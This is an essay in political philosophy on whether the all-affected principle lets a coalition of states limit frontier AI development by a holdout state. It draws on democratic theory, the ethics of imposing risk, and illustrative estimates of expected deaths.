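# May the world limit AI development by states outside an agreement?

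## The all-affected principle and states outside an AI agreement

The all-affected principle is the claim that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in making it. Political philosophers use it to decide who should take part in a democratic decision, especially when a choice made in one country affects people in another. In debates about artificial intelligence, people usually cite it on behalf of countries left out. If a group of states agrees on rules for the most powerful AI systems, those rules will also affect people in states that never signed, so the principle implies that those people should help write them. But a state that stays out and keeps building such systems may put everyone else at risk, and then the principle seems to count against that state. This second use raises the unsettled question of whether the world may limit AI development by a state that has refused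 to join an agreement, and if so, who may impose the limits.

### From Roman guardians to Robert Dahl

*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) introduces the principle through the plot of Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*. A billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, which gives some regions a milder climate and others worse storms. The Texas government is too libertarian to stop him, the federal government is too dysfunctional to notice, and people abroad have no democratic way to object, so one foreign government sends soldiers. Under the all-affected principle, everyone in the world has a claim to a say over the project, regardless of citizenship or residence, because it affects them all.

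The idea behind the all-affected principle is far older than modern democratic theory. It is usually traced to a Latin maxim, *quod omnes tangit ab omnibus approbari debet* ("what touches all must be approved by all"), which began as a narrow point of Roman private law. Melissa Lane traces the history in her chapter of Fung and Gray's *Taming Economic Power* (2024). A law of 531, under the emperor Justinian, required all the guardians of a single ward to consent before a court could end their joint guardianship, so that what touched them all in the same way was approved by all.

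Medieval lawyers used the maxim to justify early parliaments, whose members could bind the people they represented, though it originally had nothing to do with government. An essay in Liberty Fund's *Magna Carta* (2015) concedes that a cynic would call this an artificial stretch, but explains that the lawyers habitually looked for the principle beneath a text. If fairness required a hearing for guardians, they reasoned, it might require one elsewhere. Edward I of England invoked "a most just law" of this kind in his 1295 writ to the Archbishop of Canterbury (reproduced in The ORB, an online collection for medieval history).

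Lawyers loosened the rule over time. Under the law of 531, each guardian had in effect a veto, the power to block a decision alone. That is tolerable among a handful of guardians, but in a larger proceeding one absent or reluctant party could hold up a case indefinitely. Lane mentions people away in the Holy Land. This may be why the English jurist Bracton preferred a weaker wording, which required only that everyone touched be summoned to a hearing. He also left out the phrase "in the same way", so the rule could cover people with quite different things at stake. Those people had a say, meaning a part in making the decision, but could not block it.

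Lane also points out that the "all" in the Roman maxim was a definite list of people whose rights the law already recognised, and that a guardian had a right to a hearing because he had already been appointed guardian. The modern principle has no such list and covers whoever a decision affects. This makes it attractive for problems that cross borders but hard to apply, since somebody has to decide which effects count.

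Many writers trace the modern version of the all-affected principle to the American political scientist Robert Dahl. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* quotes a 1970 passage in which he complained that the great philosophers of democracy had almost totally neglected the problem of who makes up "the people". Fung and Gray quote his proposal that everyone affected by a government's decisions "should have the right to participate in that government". Dahl doubted that anyone would find a better general principle of inclusion, but he also listed reasons to worry about this one. Three residents of one city might have the same stake in its schools but very different stakes in its zoning rules, so he asked whether the list of voters should change with the subject. He also asked whether people who pay more tax should have more votes. A friend in Latin America had suggested to him, half seriously,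 that the friend's people should vote in United States elections because of what those elections do to their country. Dahl thought there might be some wisdom in the remark.

The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to those whom a decision binds. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, describes the test as whether someone is subject to the coercive enforcement of law or policy. An American tariff on coffee may ruin a grower in Colombia without binding her, so she has a claim to a say in it under the all-affected principle but not under the all-subjected one. The narrower test has the merit of producing a short list of claimants. Warren favours the wider one and thinks this merit does not justify leaving out the cross-border effects that even powerful states cannot control. Under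 the all-subjected principle, outside states have no claim to a say in an AI agreement while its members regulate only themselves, however hard the rules hit the outsiders. An outside state gains a claim once the members start enforcing limits on it.

### Why the question arises now

Frontier AI work means developing general-purpose AI systems at or near the most capable level yet reached. Proposals to limit it have become more common. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, has published a draft agreement. In June 2026, the Persuasion essay *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* called on governments to prohibit the development of AI vastly more capable than humans.

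Governments themselves have not gone as far. On 21 September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", backed by 22 political leaders. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the statement calls for mandatory testing before release and for common standards. It also calls on UN members to explore a new institution that could convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. It is not binding, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds to later negotiation. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, an opinion piece in The Indian Express, pointed out that India had not signed either and judged that no international framework "of any consequence" governed the development of frontier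 models. By the end of October, over 30 leaders had endorsed the call, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

By late November, there was still no binding worldwide agreement in force to limit frontier AI work. At the close of a summit in Barbados, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states "to begin discussions" on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Euronews reported his timetable in its headline, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The UN already has a universal forum for AI governance, but the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes governments and companies as divided over the risks, the safeguards, and who should set them.

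If a binding agreement comes, it will almost certainly begin with some states outside it. States join treaties by consent, and several of those that matter most for AI have not signed even a non-binding statement. Waiting for every state to agree can delay binding rules, as the UN talks on autonomous weapons show. Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its parties decide by consensus, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that any single country can therefore block an agreement. In November 2026 the parties agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord, with no commitment to binding rules. Campaigners quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language,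 and noted that most countries had supported work towards a treaty.

### An example with 193 states

Suppose that 120 of the United Nations' 193 member states join an agreement limiting frontier AI work. These 120 states are the coalition. The other 73 are non-members, a term that covers any state outside the agreement, whatever it does about AI.

One of the 73, the holdout, is a country of 50 million people that declines to join the agreement and continues its own frontier AI project. The other 72, the bystanders, do no frontier AI work but bear the risk of work done elsewhere. Their reasons for staying out may vary a lot. One government might object to the terms, another might lack the officials to negotiate them, and a third might not have got round to joining.

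The numbers are arbitrary, though a coalition of 120 is close in size to the membership of the weapons convention, and 50 million people are roughly 0.6 percent of the world's population. The most likely holdouts are much larger. A coalition without the United States or China could hardly coerce the missing country, even if it had every right to. A mid-sized country is a better test case because it lets us consider whether the coalition has the right to coerce an outsider separately from whether it has the power.

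To have standing is to be entitled to complain of an act, or to demand that it stop, whether or not the complaint is correct. Someone whose neighbour keeps drums of petrol in the cellar has standing to object, even if the drums turn out to be perfectly safe. A stranger in another city may judge the danger more accurately and still have no standing. Whether the holdout's project is dangerous is therefore a separate question from which of the other 192 states, if any, may demand that it stop.

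### The familiar use: outsiders claim a say

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The principle is usually taken to favour the 73 states outside the coalition. On the usual argument, the coalition's rules affect people in the holdout and the bystander states, so those people should have a say in the rules.

The second premise is easy to illustrate. Suppose the coalition forbids its members to sell advanced chips to non-members, and admits foreign AI products to its markets only if their makers meet its safety tests. Something like the second measure is already under discussion. dpa-AFX reports that the French president argued at the Barbados summit that market access should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, a declaration backed by 18 heads of state and government. The holdout would lose suppliers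 and customers. The bystanders have no project to give up, but a body in which they have no seat would still decide which AI systems they could buy, and at what price. They would also live with whatever danger the coalition's rules left in place, so a lax agreement would affect them too.

Such complaints are common. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian opinion piece, objects that the AI dialogue Washington and Beijing set up in September 2026 is a private channel between the two leading powers that does nothing to include anyone else. Dahl's Latin American friend made the same complaint about American elections half a century earlier.

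The strength of the argument depends on how one reads the principle. Dahl wrote about governments, and a coalition of states is not a government, but most contributors to Fung and Gray's collection extend the principle to companies, charities and other bodies, so this is probably not a serious obstacle. The meaning of "affected" is a bigger problem. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, say that any complete version must specify whether it means actually, probably or possibly affected, and whether all interests count or only the weightiest. Some limit seems unavoidable. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined several people who all want to marry someone who loves somebody else. That person's choice of whom to marry affects all of them, but none is entitled to a say in it. Warren limits the principle to effects on self-determination and self-development, and Carol Gould,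 in *Taming Economic Power*, limits it to serious effects on people's ability to fulfil their basic human rights. On Gould's test, a bystander that lost access to an AI system its hospitals relied on would have a strong claim against the coalition, while a holdout whose software firms lost some export income would have a much weaker one.

A say in a decision can take several forms. The obvious one is a vote, and Robert Goodin has argued for giving everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that possibly affects them. Weaker forms include a right for outsiders to speak before the coalition decides, or a duty on the coalition to study how its rules affect them. Gould accepts that the right form varies with the case, but she thinks decision-makers must hear from distant people rather than merely imagine how they will fare. Few versions of the principle give each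 outsider a veto, and on the reading that Lane finds in Bracton, the 73 could claim only a hearing.

These writers are all concerned with people, but the parties in the example are states. Applying their arguments to it requires the further assumption that the holdout's government may speak for its 50 million people. The Roman rule offers some precedent, since the guardians spoke for a ward, but the analogy depends on how well the government represents its people. Terry Macdonald, whose chapter Fung and Gray summarise, argues that communities affected by global supply chains may bypass governments more beholden to companies than to citizens. A government that had staked its country's future on one frontier project might well fit that description.

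Anna Stilz, in the same collection, objects that the all-affected principle can damage self-determination because it gives outsiders who do not share a group's values and priorities influence over its decisions. The coalition's 120 members could likewise reply that they are deciding how to run their own laboratories and need not consult anyone else. That seems a fair answer for a rule about domestic laboratories, at least where outsiders' basic interests are not at stake. It is much less convincing for a ban on selling chips to non-members, because the purpose of that ban is to change what happens in other countries.

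## The same principle applied to the outsider's own AI work

The outsiders' usual complaint is about a decision the coalition makes, namely its rules. But the holdout also makes a decision when it carries on with frontier AI work, and people elsewhere have no part in that one. Applying the all-affected principle to the holdout's decision produces the reversed argument:

1. Those affected by a decision should have a say in it.
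2. The holdout's decision to do frontier AI work affects everyone by putting them at risk.
3. So everyone should have a say in that decision.
4. The coalition may exercise that say.
5. So the coalition may limit the work.

Steps 1 to 3 are the strong part. Step 3 follows from the first two if exposing people to a risk counts as affecting them, and at some level of risk it surely does. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, gives the example of the Barsebäck nuclear plant, which stood on the south coast of Sweden, across the water from Copenhagen. All of Copenhagen lay within 40 kilometres of it. Swedish voters, through their parliament, controlled where the plant went and how it was run. It is hard to believe that the plant was none of the Danes' business, since they would arguably have borne most of the burden of a serious accident, yet they had hardly any influence.

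Still, a Danish claim to a say in Barsebäck is not a Danish right to close it. The same distinction applies to the holdout. "Everyone" in step 3 includes the people of the 120 coalition states, the 72 bystanders and the holdout itself, which has 50 million people. Each person gets a share in one decision. Step 4 then gives the whole decision to the coalition, which steps 1 to 3 do not justify.

The gap matters even though 120 states are a majority of 193, because they would win a worldwide vote only if nearly all of them voted the same way. If the coalition sets its policy by simple majority among its members, 61 governments are enough to order a shutdown of the holdout's project. If the 59 dissenting members and the 73 non-members all opposed the shutdown, the same proposal would lose a vote of all states by 132 to 61.

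Step 5 depends on what kind of say people have. Lagerspetz (2015) criticises the principle in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* and thinks that being affected usually gives people only a right to a hearing. They may present their view, complain or appeal, and sometimes demand that the decision-maker reconsider. A holdout that held hearings, listened and then continued its work would meet that standard. A vote gives people a stronger say, but they can be outvoted. Only a veto would let the coalition stop the work by itself, but giving everyone affected a veto leads to deadlock, because the holdout's people are affected too. A bystander could veto the project and the holdout could veto the ban, so someone would still have to decide whether the work was allowed by default.

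### Goodin on who counts as affected

The meaning of step 2 depends on what "affected" means. The best-known discussion is Robert Goodin's paper *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Goodin starts with the puzzle of how a democracy gets its first electorate. The people cannot choose it by voting, because somebody must already be entitled to vote on the question. According to unsigned 2021 reading notes on the paper, he considers the possibility that democratic theory doesn't specify who should vote. Most scholars reject that, since white-ruled Rhodesia and the Soviet Union would then count as democracies.

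In practice, countries build their electorates on shared territory or shared history. Goodin sees some logic in this, because people who live near each other tend to affect each other. But in that case, territory is only a rough guide to the connected interests that matter. He also finds the all-subjected principle too narrow, since a national fishing quota binds only that country's fishermen but affects foreign ones too.

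So Goodin arrives at the all-affected principle, but finds its most natural reading incoherent. On that reading, the people entitled to a say are those whom the decision actually affects, and who they are depends on which way the decision goes. Suppose the holdout's parliament is about to vote on whether to start its project. If it votes yes, people everywhere will be at risk and should have had a say, but if it votes no, life abroad goes on as before and they should not have. Nobody can list the eligible voters until the result is in. And if foreigners took part and defeated the project, it would turn out that they had no right to take part.

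Goodin's remedy is to include everyone the decision could possibly affect, meaning anyone whose position would change from the existing situation under any possible outcome. The list of people to include is therefore fixed before the vote, and for the holdout's AI project it covers the rest of the world.

But somebody also has to choose which outcomes are on the ballot. If a holdout asked the whole world only whether to build its system in the spring or in the autumn, nobody could vote against building it. Goodin concludes that the electorate must include people affected by anything that might have been on the agenda, and almost anything might have been. Lagerspetz gives the example of a dollar, which could be spent on any purpose, so everyone in the world has a potential interest in how it is spent. In a passage that Lagerspetz quotes, Goodin grants that, ideally, nearly everyone alive would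 have a vote on nearly every decision, wherever it is made. He admits that this is not feasible and asks which workable arrangement would come closest.

Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, restates the principle with one small change, so that it covers everyone who will *probably* be affected by any possible decision arising from any possible agenda. He still thinks this includes just about everyone for just about every decision. Where it doesn't, he sees no harm in including too many people, since those with no interest in a question will vote at random and their votes will cancel out.

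That last claim is weaker than it sounds. Lagerspetz imagines a thousand affected people voting alongside a million unaffected ones, and objects that real people often vote out of prejudice or on trivial interests. There is a problem even if the unaffected people vote at random, because a million random votes typically leave a gap of around a thousand between the two sides. If the affected people split 600 to 400, the side with 400 would win about 42 percent of the time.

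Goodin's reading is too broad for the reversed argument. It makes step 2 true almost automatically, before anyone has shown that frontier AI work is dangerous, but it also makes the same claim true of the holdout's school budget and the coalition's farm subsidies. If everyone should have a say in everything, the principle gives no special reason for outsiders to control AI work. Lagerspetz makes the more general complaint that people hoped to use the all-affected principle to draw boundaries between decision-making bodies, but on Goodin's reading the ideal has no boundaries.

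Arrhenius thinks there is a middle way between counting only those a decision actually affects and counting nearly everyone. On his view, people are affected if the options in front of the decision-maker differ in value for them. In his example, one policy gives group X 10 units of benefit and takes 10 from group Y, while the other gives X 5 and leaves Y as it was. Group Y has 10 units at stake whichever policy is chosen, so it belongs among the decision-makers from the start. His view excludes people who would have had something at stake only in some other choice. He would also let people's influence vary with how much they have at stake, and perhaps with the probability that they have anything at stake.

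This version suits the reversed argument much better. The holdout can continue its project or stop, and if continuing endangers people abroad, they have a stake in that choice but not in the school budget. Step 2 becomes a substantive claim that needs evidence. But step 3 no longer gives everyone an equal share. The holdout's citizens would run the same risk as everyone else but might also gain or lose an industry, so they could be entitled to more than the 0.6 percent of the say that their share of the population suggests. Oddly, a citizen whose expected gains exactly offset the danger to her would have no stake, and therefore no say, even though she would still live with the danger.

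Arrhenius's version also leaves Goodin's question about the agenda open. If the holdout's government asks only whether to build its system quickly or slowly, and both are equally dangerous to people abroad, those people have nothing at stake in the choice. The government can therefore exclude them by how it frames the question. To prevent this, people abroad need some say in setting the options as well as in choosing between them.

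Goodin's idea of coming close to the ideal doesn't rescue step 4. If the whole world cannot vote on the holdout's project, it doesn't follow that 120 states are the next best thing, or even better than one. Lagerspetz shows that the reasons against giving a decision to everyone may also be reasons against giving it to the next largest group. Closeness also depends on the measure, since the coalition may be closer to the ideal in the number of people it covers, while a democratic holdout may be closer in whether the people covered have any control over their government.

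### The alternatives in Goodin's title

The "alternatives" in Goodin's title are ways of dealing with affected people who have no vote. The reading notes describe two. One is to limit a body's power to matters in which its own voters have a direct interest. The other is to compensate the outsiders whom its decisions affect, under laws agreed by the whole world.

A worldwide franchise would give a vote to everyone a body's decisions affect, whereas limiting the body's power restricts it to decisions that affect only its existing voters. Goodin applies similar reasoning to future generations, who cannot vote today however much today's decisions affect them. He argues that democracies owe them "the vote, or equivalent protections", and that a majority that ignores their interests acts undemocratically, even if it followed every procedure.

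The coalition's members may regulate their own laboratories, but the coalition should not make rules that govern the 73 non-members, because they have no vote in it. The same principle limits the holdout. Its parliament may decide matters that concern its own 50 million people, but it may not decide alone on frontier AI work if that work endangers the other eight billion or so people, who have no vote there.

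The coalition has no authority to govern the holdout, even though the holdout has no authority to endanger the world. Anyone who wants the coalition to step in must therefore show that it has a right to enforce the limit on the holdout, and a claim to a say does not establish that right.

*Defining the demos* (2012) also shifts the focus away from voting. It argues that democracy is about people's agency, so we should focus on "the permissible limits of action, rather than who makes the decision". This seems a more promising way to argue against the holdout. If the holdout's work exposes others to more danger than anyone may impose, even a unanimous vote of its own citizens would not make the work permissible. If the danger is within that limit, the coalition needs another ground for complaint.

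Compensation also applies to both sides. The coalition might owe money to a bystander whose hospitals lost access to an AI system, and perhaps to the holdout for lost trade. The holdout might owe money to everyone it puts at risk, which could be a far larger sum. If, for illustration, its project had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths. At $1 million per death, a low figure by the standards of rich countries, the holdout would owe $800 billion. For a country of 50 million people producing $20,000 each, that is 80 percent of a year's output. The holdout would also have to pay in advance, because nobody would be alive to receive the money if the project killed everyone.

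### One man in Texas

Fung and Gray's example from *Termination Shock* is a good test of the reversed argument. In it, a billionaire cools the planet by firing sulphur into the sky from Texas, and a foreign government sends soldiers. The sulphur stands for the holdout's AI work, and the foreign government stands for the coalition. The example has the same form as the argument, but one can judge it without first deciding how dangerous AI is.

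Steps 1 to 3 still hold, since the project changes the climate for everyone, but step 4 is much weaker. The invaders act in the name of "climate peacekeeping", but people whom the project saves from rising seas also have a claim to a say, and they would presumably want the gun to keep firing. The invading country is making a decision that belongs to all the affected countries. A coalition of 120 states is much more representative, but it too would be deciding for people who never asked it to.

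A defender of the soldiers could reply, with some force, that the billionaire acted alone first and that they are only pausing his project until everyone can decide. But suddenly stopping the cooling would also affect everyone, because it could cause the rapid warming that gives the novel its title. Halting an AI project has no obvious equivalent of that rebound, so a temporary halt is easier to defend. Even so, the reply only supports a halt until the world can vote, and a permanent ban would need a further argument.

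Now suppose the billionaire runs a state. Fung and Gray imagine a similar case, in which the United States is well governed and its people expect to gain from the project and fully support it. Under the all-affected principle, that support counts, but it comes from only some of the people affected, so it cannot settle the claims of people abroad.

Two critics of the principle would be more sympathetic to the state. Lagerspetz says that American decisions may affect him more than those of his own government in Finland, and that this may oblige Washington to consider his interests, but he denies that it gives him a right to take part in American politics. Anna Stilz, in *Self Determination and the All Affected Principle*, argues that people are entitled to make some choices alone even when those choices affect others, within limits set by duties of justice. She is writing about individuals,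 but one could easily make a similar claim for a self-governing people. That claim would protect a state's choice of official language. Whether it would also protect changing the world's climate or building a dangerous AI system depends on where the limits of justice lie, which being a state does not settle.

The case changes more if most people gain. The project would then probably win a vote in which everyone has a say, so the all-affected principle would favour the billionaire. Likewise, if most governments expected the holdout's AI work to bring them cheap medicines and thought the danger small, step 3 would lead to permission, so the reversed argument does not inherently favour limits.

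The outcome of the vote may depend on how votes are weighted. Suppose six billion people each gain 1 unit from the cooling and two billion each lose 5. With one vote each, the project wins by three to one. If votes are in proportion to stakes, the opponents win by ten to six. Fung and Gray call this second allocation more natural, though harder to carry out. Lagerspetz thinks that only harms can create a right to take part, and on that view only the two billion would vote. Goodin holds that a democracy may not take people's lives, liberty or property without due process, however large the majority, and he would presumably say the same of a worldwide democracy.

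Finally, suppose the billionaire offers everyone in the world a vote and promises to abide by the result. If the offer is genuine and others help to write the question, he has met the demand in step 3. If he won, a government that invaded anyway would be the one overriding everyone else's say. The government could still argue that the project was too harmful for any vote to permit, but it could no longer appeal to the all-affected principle.

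The holdout could make the same offer to the other 192 states, and so could the coalition. If each state had one vote and all the coalition's members supported the limits, the coalition would win by 120 to 73 even if every non-member opposed them. If the coalition refused to hold such a vote, the holdout could fairly ask why the coalition's members should have a say in its project when it had no say in their rules.

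## Whether one state's AI work affects everyone

A worldwide vote on the holdout's project makes sense only if the project affects the whole world. Step 2 of the reversed argument claims that the project affects everyone because it puts everyone at risk. But most risks never lead to harm. If the holdout runs its project for ten years without a disaster, people abroad may live exactly as they would have without the project, and a critic could say that it never affected them.

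### Whether a risk that comes to nothing affects anyone

*'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* (Bowen 2022) describes a woman whose housemate plays Russian roulette on her while she sleeps. The gun doesn't fire, and the housemate never plays again. If the sleeper never finds out, she suffers no injury, fear or disrupted plans. Almost everyone would agree that the housemate did something seriously wrong, but it is hard to say what the sleeper lost.

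One answer is that the risk was itself a harm. The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein defends this view by appealing to what people want. On one common theory of wellbeing, a person's life goes worse when her desires are frustrated, even if she doesn't know it. People generally want not to be in danger, so the housemate harmed the sleeper by endangering her. By the same reasoning, the holdout harms everyone abroad who would rather not be exposed to its project, from the day the work begins.

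Bowen replies that people usually want to avoid danger only because they want to avoid getting hurt. He borrows the example of Dan, who wants snow in the mountains only so that he can ski. If it snows but Dan doesn't go, the snow does him no good. Similarly, frustrating someone's desire for safety does her no harm if she stays unhurt. Some people also lack that desire. A newborn has no views about risk, and an AI enthusiast abroad may want the holdout to continue regardless of the danger. Finkelstein's account implies that the risk harms neither of them, even though the project could kill both.

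Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, argues instead that imposing a risk can harm people by reducing their autonomy. A person needs a good range of options to run her own life, and he thinks a risk can remove options as a trap does. Even if nobody steps in the trap, it takes away the option of walking safely across that ground. He concedes that some risks take nothing away. For example, a trap in a remote forest makes no difference to someone who lives and works in a city.

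Oberdiek's account fits an AI catastrophe rather badly. Someone who learns of a trap on one path can take another, and she loses the use of the first. If the danger is that everyone will die, people can't avoid it by choosing another option, but until it happens they can do everything they could do before. Bowen makes a related point about the sleeper, who wasn't choosing anything when her housemate pulled the trigger. He adds that babies and people in the later stages of Alzheimer's disease have no autonomy of this kind to lose, yet playing Russian roulette with them is plainly wrong. The account works better for smaller dangers. If hospitals abroad stop using networked systems because AI agents might break into them, they have lost a useful option even if no attack ever comes.

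Bowen also objects more generally to treating risk as harm. Suppose someone exposes one person to a 50 percent chance of electrocution and another to a 25 percent chance. If the shock is a harm of 100 and, for illustration, each risk is a harm in proportion to its probability, the risk alone harms the first person by 50 and the second by 25. If both get the shock, the first has suffered 150 and the second 125. That seems absurd, because the same thing has happened to both.

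Finkelstein answers that the harm of the shock absorbs the harm of the risk, so each person ends up at 100. Bowen thinks the problem remains in another form. The first person was already at 50 and the second at 25, so the shock makes the first worse off by 50 and the second by 75. The harm done by an electric shock would then depend on how likely it had been, which is hard to believe.

Bowen is probably right that risk is not itself a harm, but he still thinks the housemate's act matters morally for some reason other than harm. According to a 2013 review of Oberdiek's article in Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, the victim's distress cannot be the reason either. If imposing a risk is wrong in itself, it is wrong whether or not anyone gets hurt or upset.

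Some areas of law are much stricter about requiring harm. Adar and Perry (2022), in *Negligence Without Harm*, say that one of the most basic rules of negligence law is that a person cannot sue over a risk, even an unreasonable one, unless it caused actual harm. They think the rule deserves a challenge. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, argues that imposing a statistical risk, meaning one defined by how often people in a similar position come to harm, should be neither a civil wrong nor a crime, at least if both require harm.

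These arguments are about who should pay damages or face punishment, which a court can decide after the event. But people need a say when the holdout's parliament votes on the project, before anyone knows whether a catastrophe will follow. If they had to wait to see who was harmed, they would get their say too late, and if the project killed everyone, they would never get it. A rule for giving people a say therefore has to depend on what might happen to them, as Goodin concluded from a different argument. Someone whose chance of living through the next decade depends on a decision has an interest in it when it is made. That is enough for step 2, even if Finkelstein and Oberdiek are both wrong.

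### How small a chance counts

If a chance of harm can affect people, we need to know how large the chance must be. Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, uses the example of making toast. There is some chance, perhaps one in several billion, that the toaster starts a fire that kills the neighbour. If every chance counts, the neighbour has a claim to a say in whether the toast is made, and nearly every action affects everyone. The natural remedy is to ignore chances below some threshold.

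But low-probability risks are not all alike. Suppose we set the threshold at one in 500,000. Smith imagines an attacker who picks at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet, then spins the cylinder, aims at someone and pulls the trigger. With six chambers in each revolver, the chance of death is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold. Yet hardly anyone would consider this comparable to making toast.

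A threshold also gives odd results when many people share a risk. In another of Smith's examples, taken from David McCarthy, a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. He can dump it in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who would then have a one in 1,000 chance of harm, or in a river with a million people downstream, who would each have a one in a million chance. If the threshold lies between those two figures, only dumping it in the pond counts as affecting anybody. But if the risks are independent, dumping it in the river has about a 63 percent chance of harming at least one person.

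The same difficulty is much worse for a risk of extinction. If an AI project had just under a one in 500,000 chance of killing all 8.2 billion people, a threshold at that level would count it as affecting nobody. But multiplying the chance by the number of people gives about 16,000 expected deaths, and few governments would approve a factory expected to kill that many. A stricter rule that counted only likely harms would be even worse, since it would ignore a 49 percent chance of extinction.

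McCarthy abandons the threshold and holds that every risk infringes a right, however slightly, but that good enough reasons can justify the infringement. This gets the river case right, because dumping the chemical would infringe a million people's rights. Smith objects that it makes rights very easy to override, since a wish for toast would justify infringing the neighbour's. That is a serious problem for a theory of rights, but perhaps less so for a theory about who should have a say. As Arrhenius suggests, people's influence can vary with what they have at stake. The neighbour's stake in the toast is so small that everyone can ignore it without treating small chances of enormous harms as equally trivial.

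So it seems better to consider the probability and size of the harm together. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* reports that nobody has proposed a credible way to derive a probability limit for rights, and adds that setting one without considering the activity's benefits would be implausible.

Multiplying probability by harm has its own weakness, though, because it gives weight to chances too small for anyone to measure. A one in 8.2 billion chance of killing everyone has the same expected toll as the certain death of one person, and an opponent of almost any new technology could claim to have found a chance that small. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, write that people generally agree that the risk of human extinction from AI is "non-zero". That doesn't establish much, because a non-zero risk can be negligible. Their case for regulation relies on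 the size of the possible harm and on the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious and irreversible damage. Even so, one would want some evidence of the danger beyond the fact that people can imagine it.

Smith suggests measuring risk instead by how much explanation the harm would need if it happened. If the attacker's gun went off, nobody would need an explanation, since the bullet had to be in some chamber. If making toast killed the neighbour, people would look for one, such as faulty wiring, a gas leak or a failure to raise the alarm. On this measure, Russian roulette is always a high risk, however many revolvers there are, and making toast is always a low one.

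When Smith's test is applied to AI, the result depends on how a catastrophe would come about. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the draft agreement published by MIRI. The paper begins with the claim, from the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. If that is true, extinction would need no more explanation than the gun going off. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would take a long series of separate failures will see it as more like the house fire. The test doesn't show which view is right, but it gives people who disagree something more definite to argue about than a number.

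An actual agreement would probably avoid these difficulties by limiting something easier to measure. Scher and colleagues propose banning any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and monitoring runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. They admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, so they set the limits low. A state outside the agreement could therefore exceed the limit and still claim, perhaps truthfully, that its system was harmless.

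### How much danger one project adds

Suppose, for illustration, that a state outside the agreement has 50 million people and runs an AI project with a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone in the world. With a world population of 8.2 billion, the expected number of deaths is about 8.2 million. Of these, 50,000, or 0.6 percent, would be in that state.

An expected number of deaths is an average and does not predict what will happen. In this example, there is a one in 1,000 chance that everyone dies, and otherwise nobody does. A pollutant that gave each person in the world an independent one in 1,000 chance of death would have the same average, but it would almost certainly kill about 8.2 million people. Many would think the AI project worse because extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, a loss the calculation does not count.

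Because only 0.6 percent of the expected deaths would be at home, a government could approve such a project without being reckless. If each expected death is valued at $1 million, the same low figure as before, a government that counts only its own citizens will put the cost of the risk at $50 billion. If it expects the project to earn the country $100 billion, going ahead will seem worthwhile. But the cost to the whole world is $8.2 trillion. The government may have the probability right and still make a terrible decision, because it has left out more than 99 percent of the expected deaths. People abroad therefore have good reason to want a say in the decision.

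Stopping the holdout removes only part of the risk if other developers continue. Suppose there are five developers, including the holdout, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them causes one is 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or about 95.1 percent, so the joint risk is 4.9 percent. Without the holdout, it is 3.9 percent. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that reduction of about one percentage point would prevent roughly 79 million expected deaths, but about four fifths of the risk would remain. If the other four developers work in coalition countries, the holdout can object that it is being singled out while those countries create most of the risk.

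Stopping the holdout alone may not make anyone safer if the developers' risks are not independent. Suppose all five use the same methods, and there is a 1 percent chance that those methods are fatal, whoever uses them. The joint risk is then 1 percent with either five developers or four.

This resembles a well-known problem about harm. Bowen works with a standard definition on which an event harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. In one case he mentions, Ann shoots Beth, but Anna would have shot her if Ann hadn't. Beth is no worse off than she would otherwise have been, yet most people would say that Ann harmed her. The holdout might argue that others would build the same system anyway, which is as poor an excuse as it would be for Ann. But stopping Ann would save Beth only if somebody also stopped Anna.

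If the other four developers stop, the holdout's 1 percent is all the risk that remains, and stopping the holdout removes it. So the effect of the holdout's work on everyone else depends partly on what the other developers do, and is clearest when the coalition follows its own rules.

### What the evidence supports

No one has measured the real probability. Druzin and colleagues say there is no scientific consensus on it, and that most experts who warn of an existential threat do not claim that it is likely. Scher and colleagues, who are much more worried, report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The majority gave lower odds.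 They also cite Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent, though such a catastrophe would not necessarily mean extinction.

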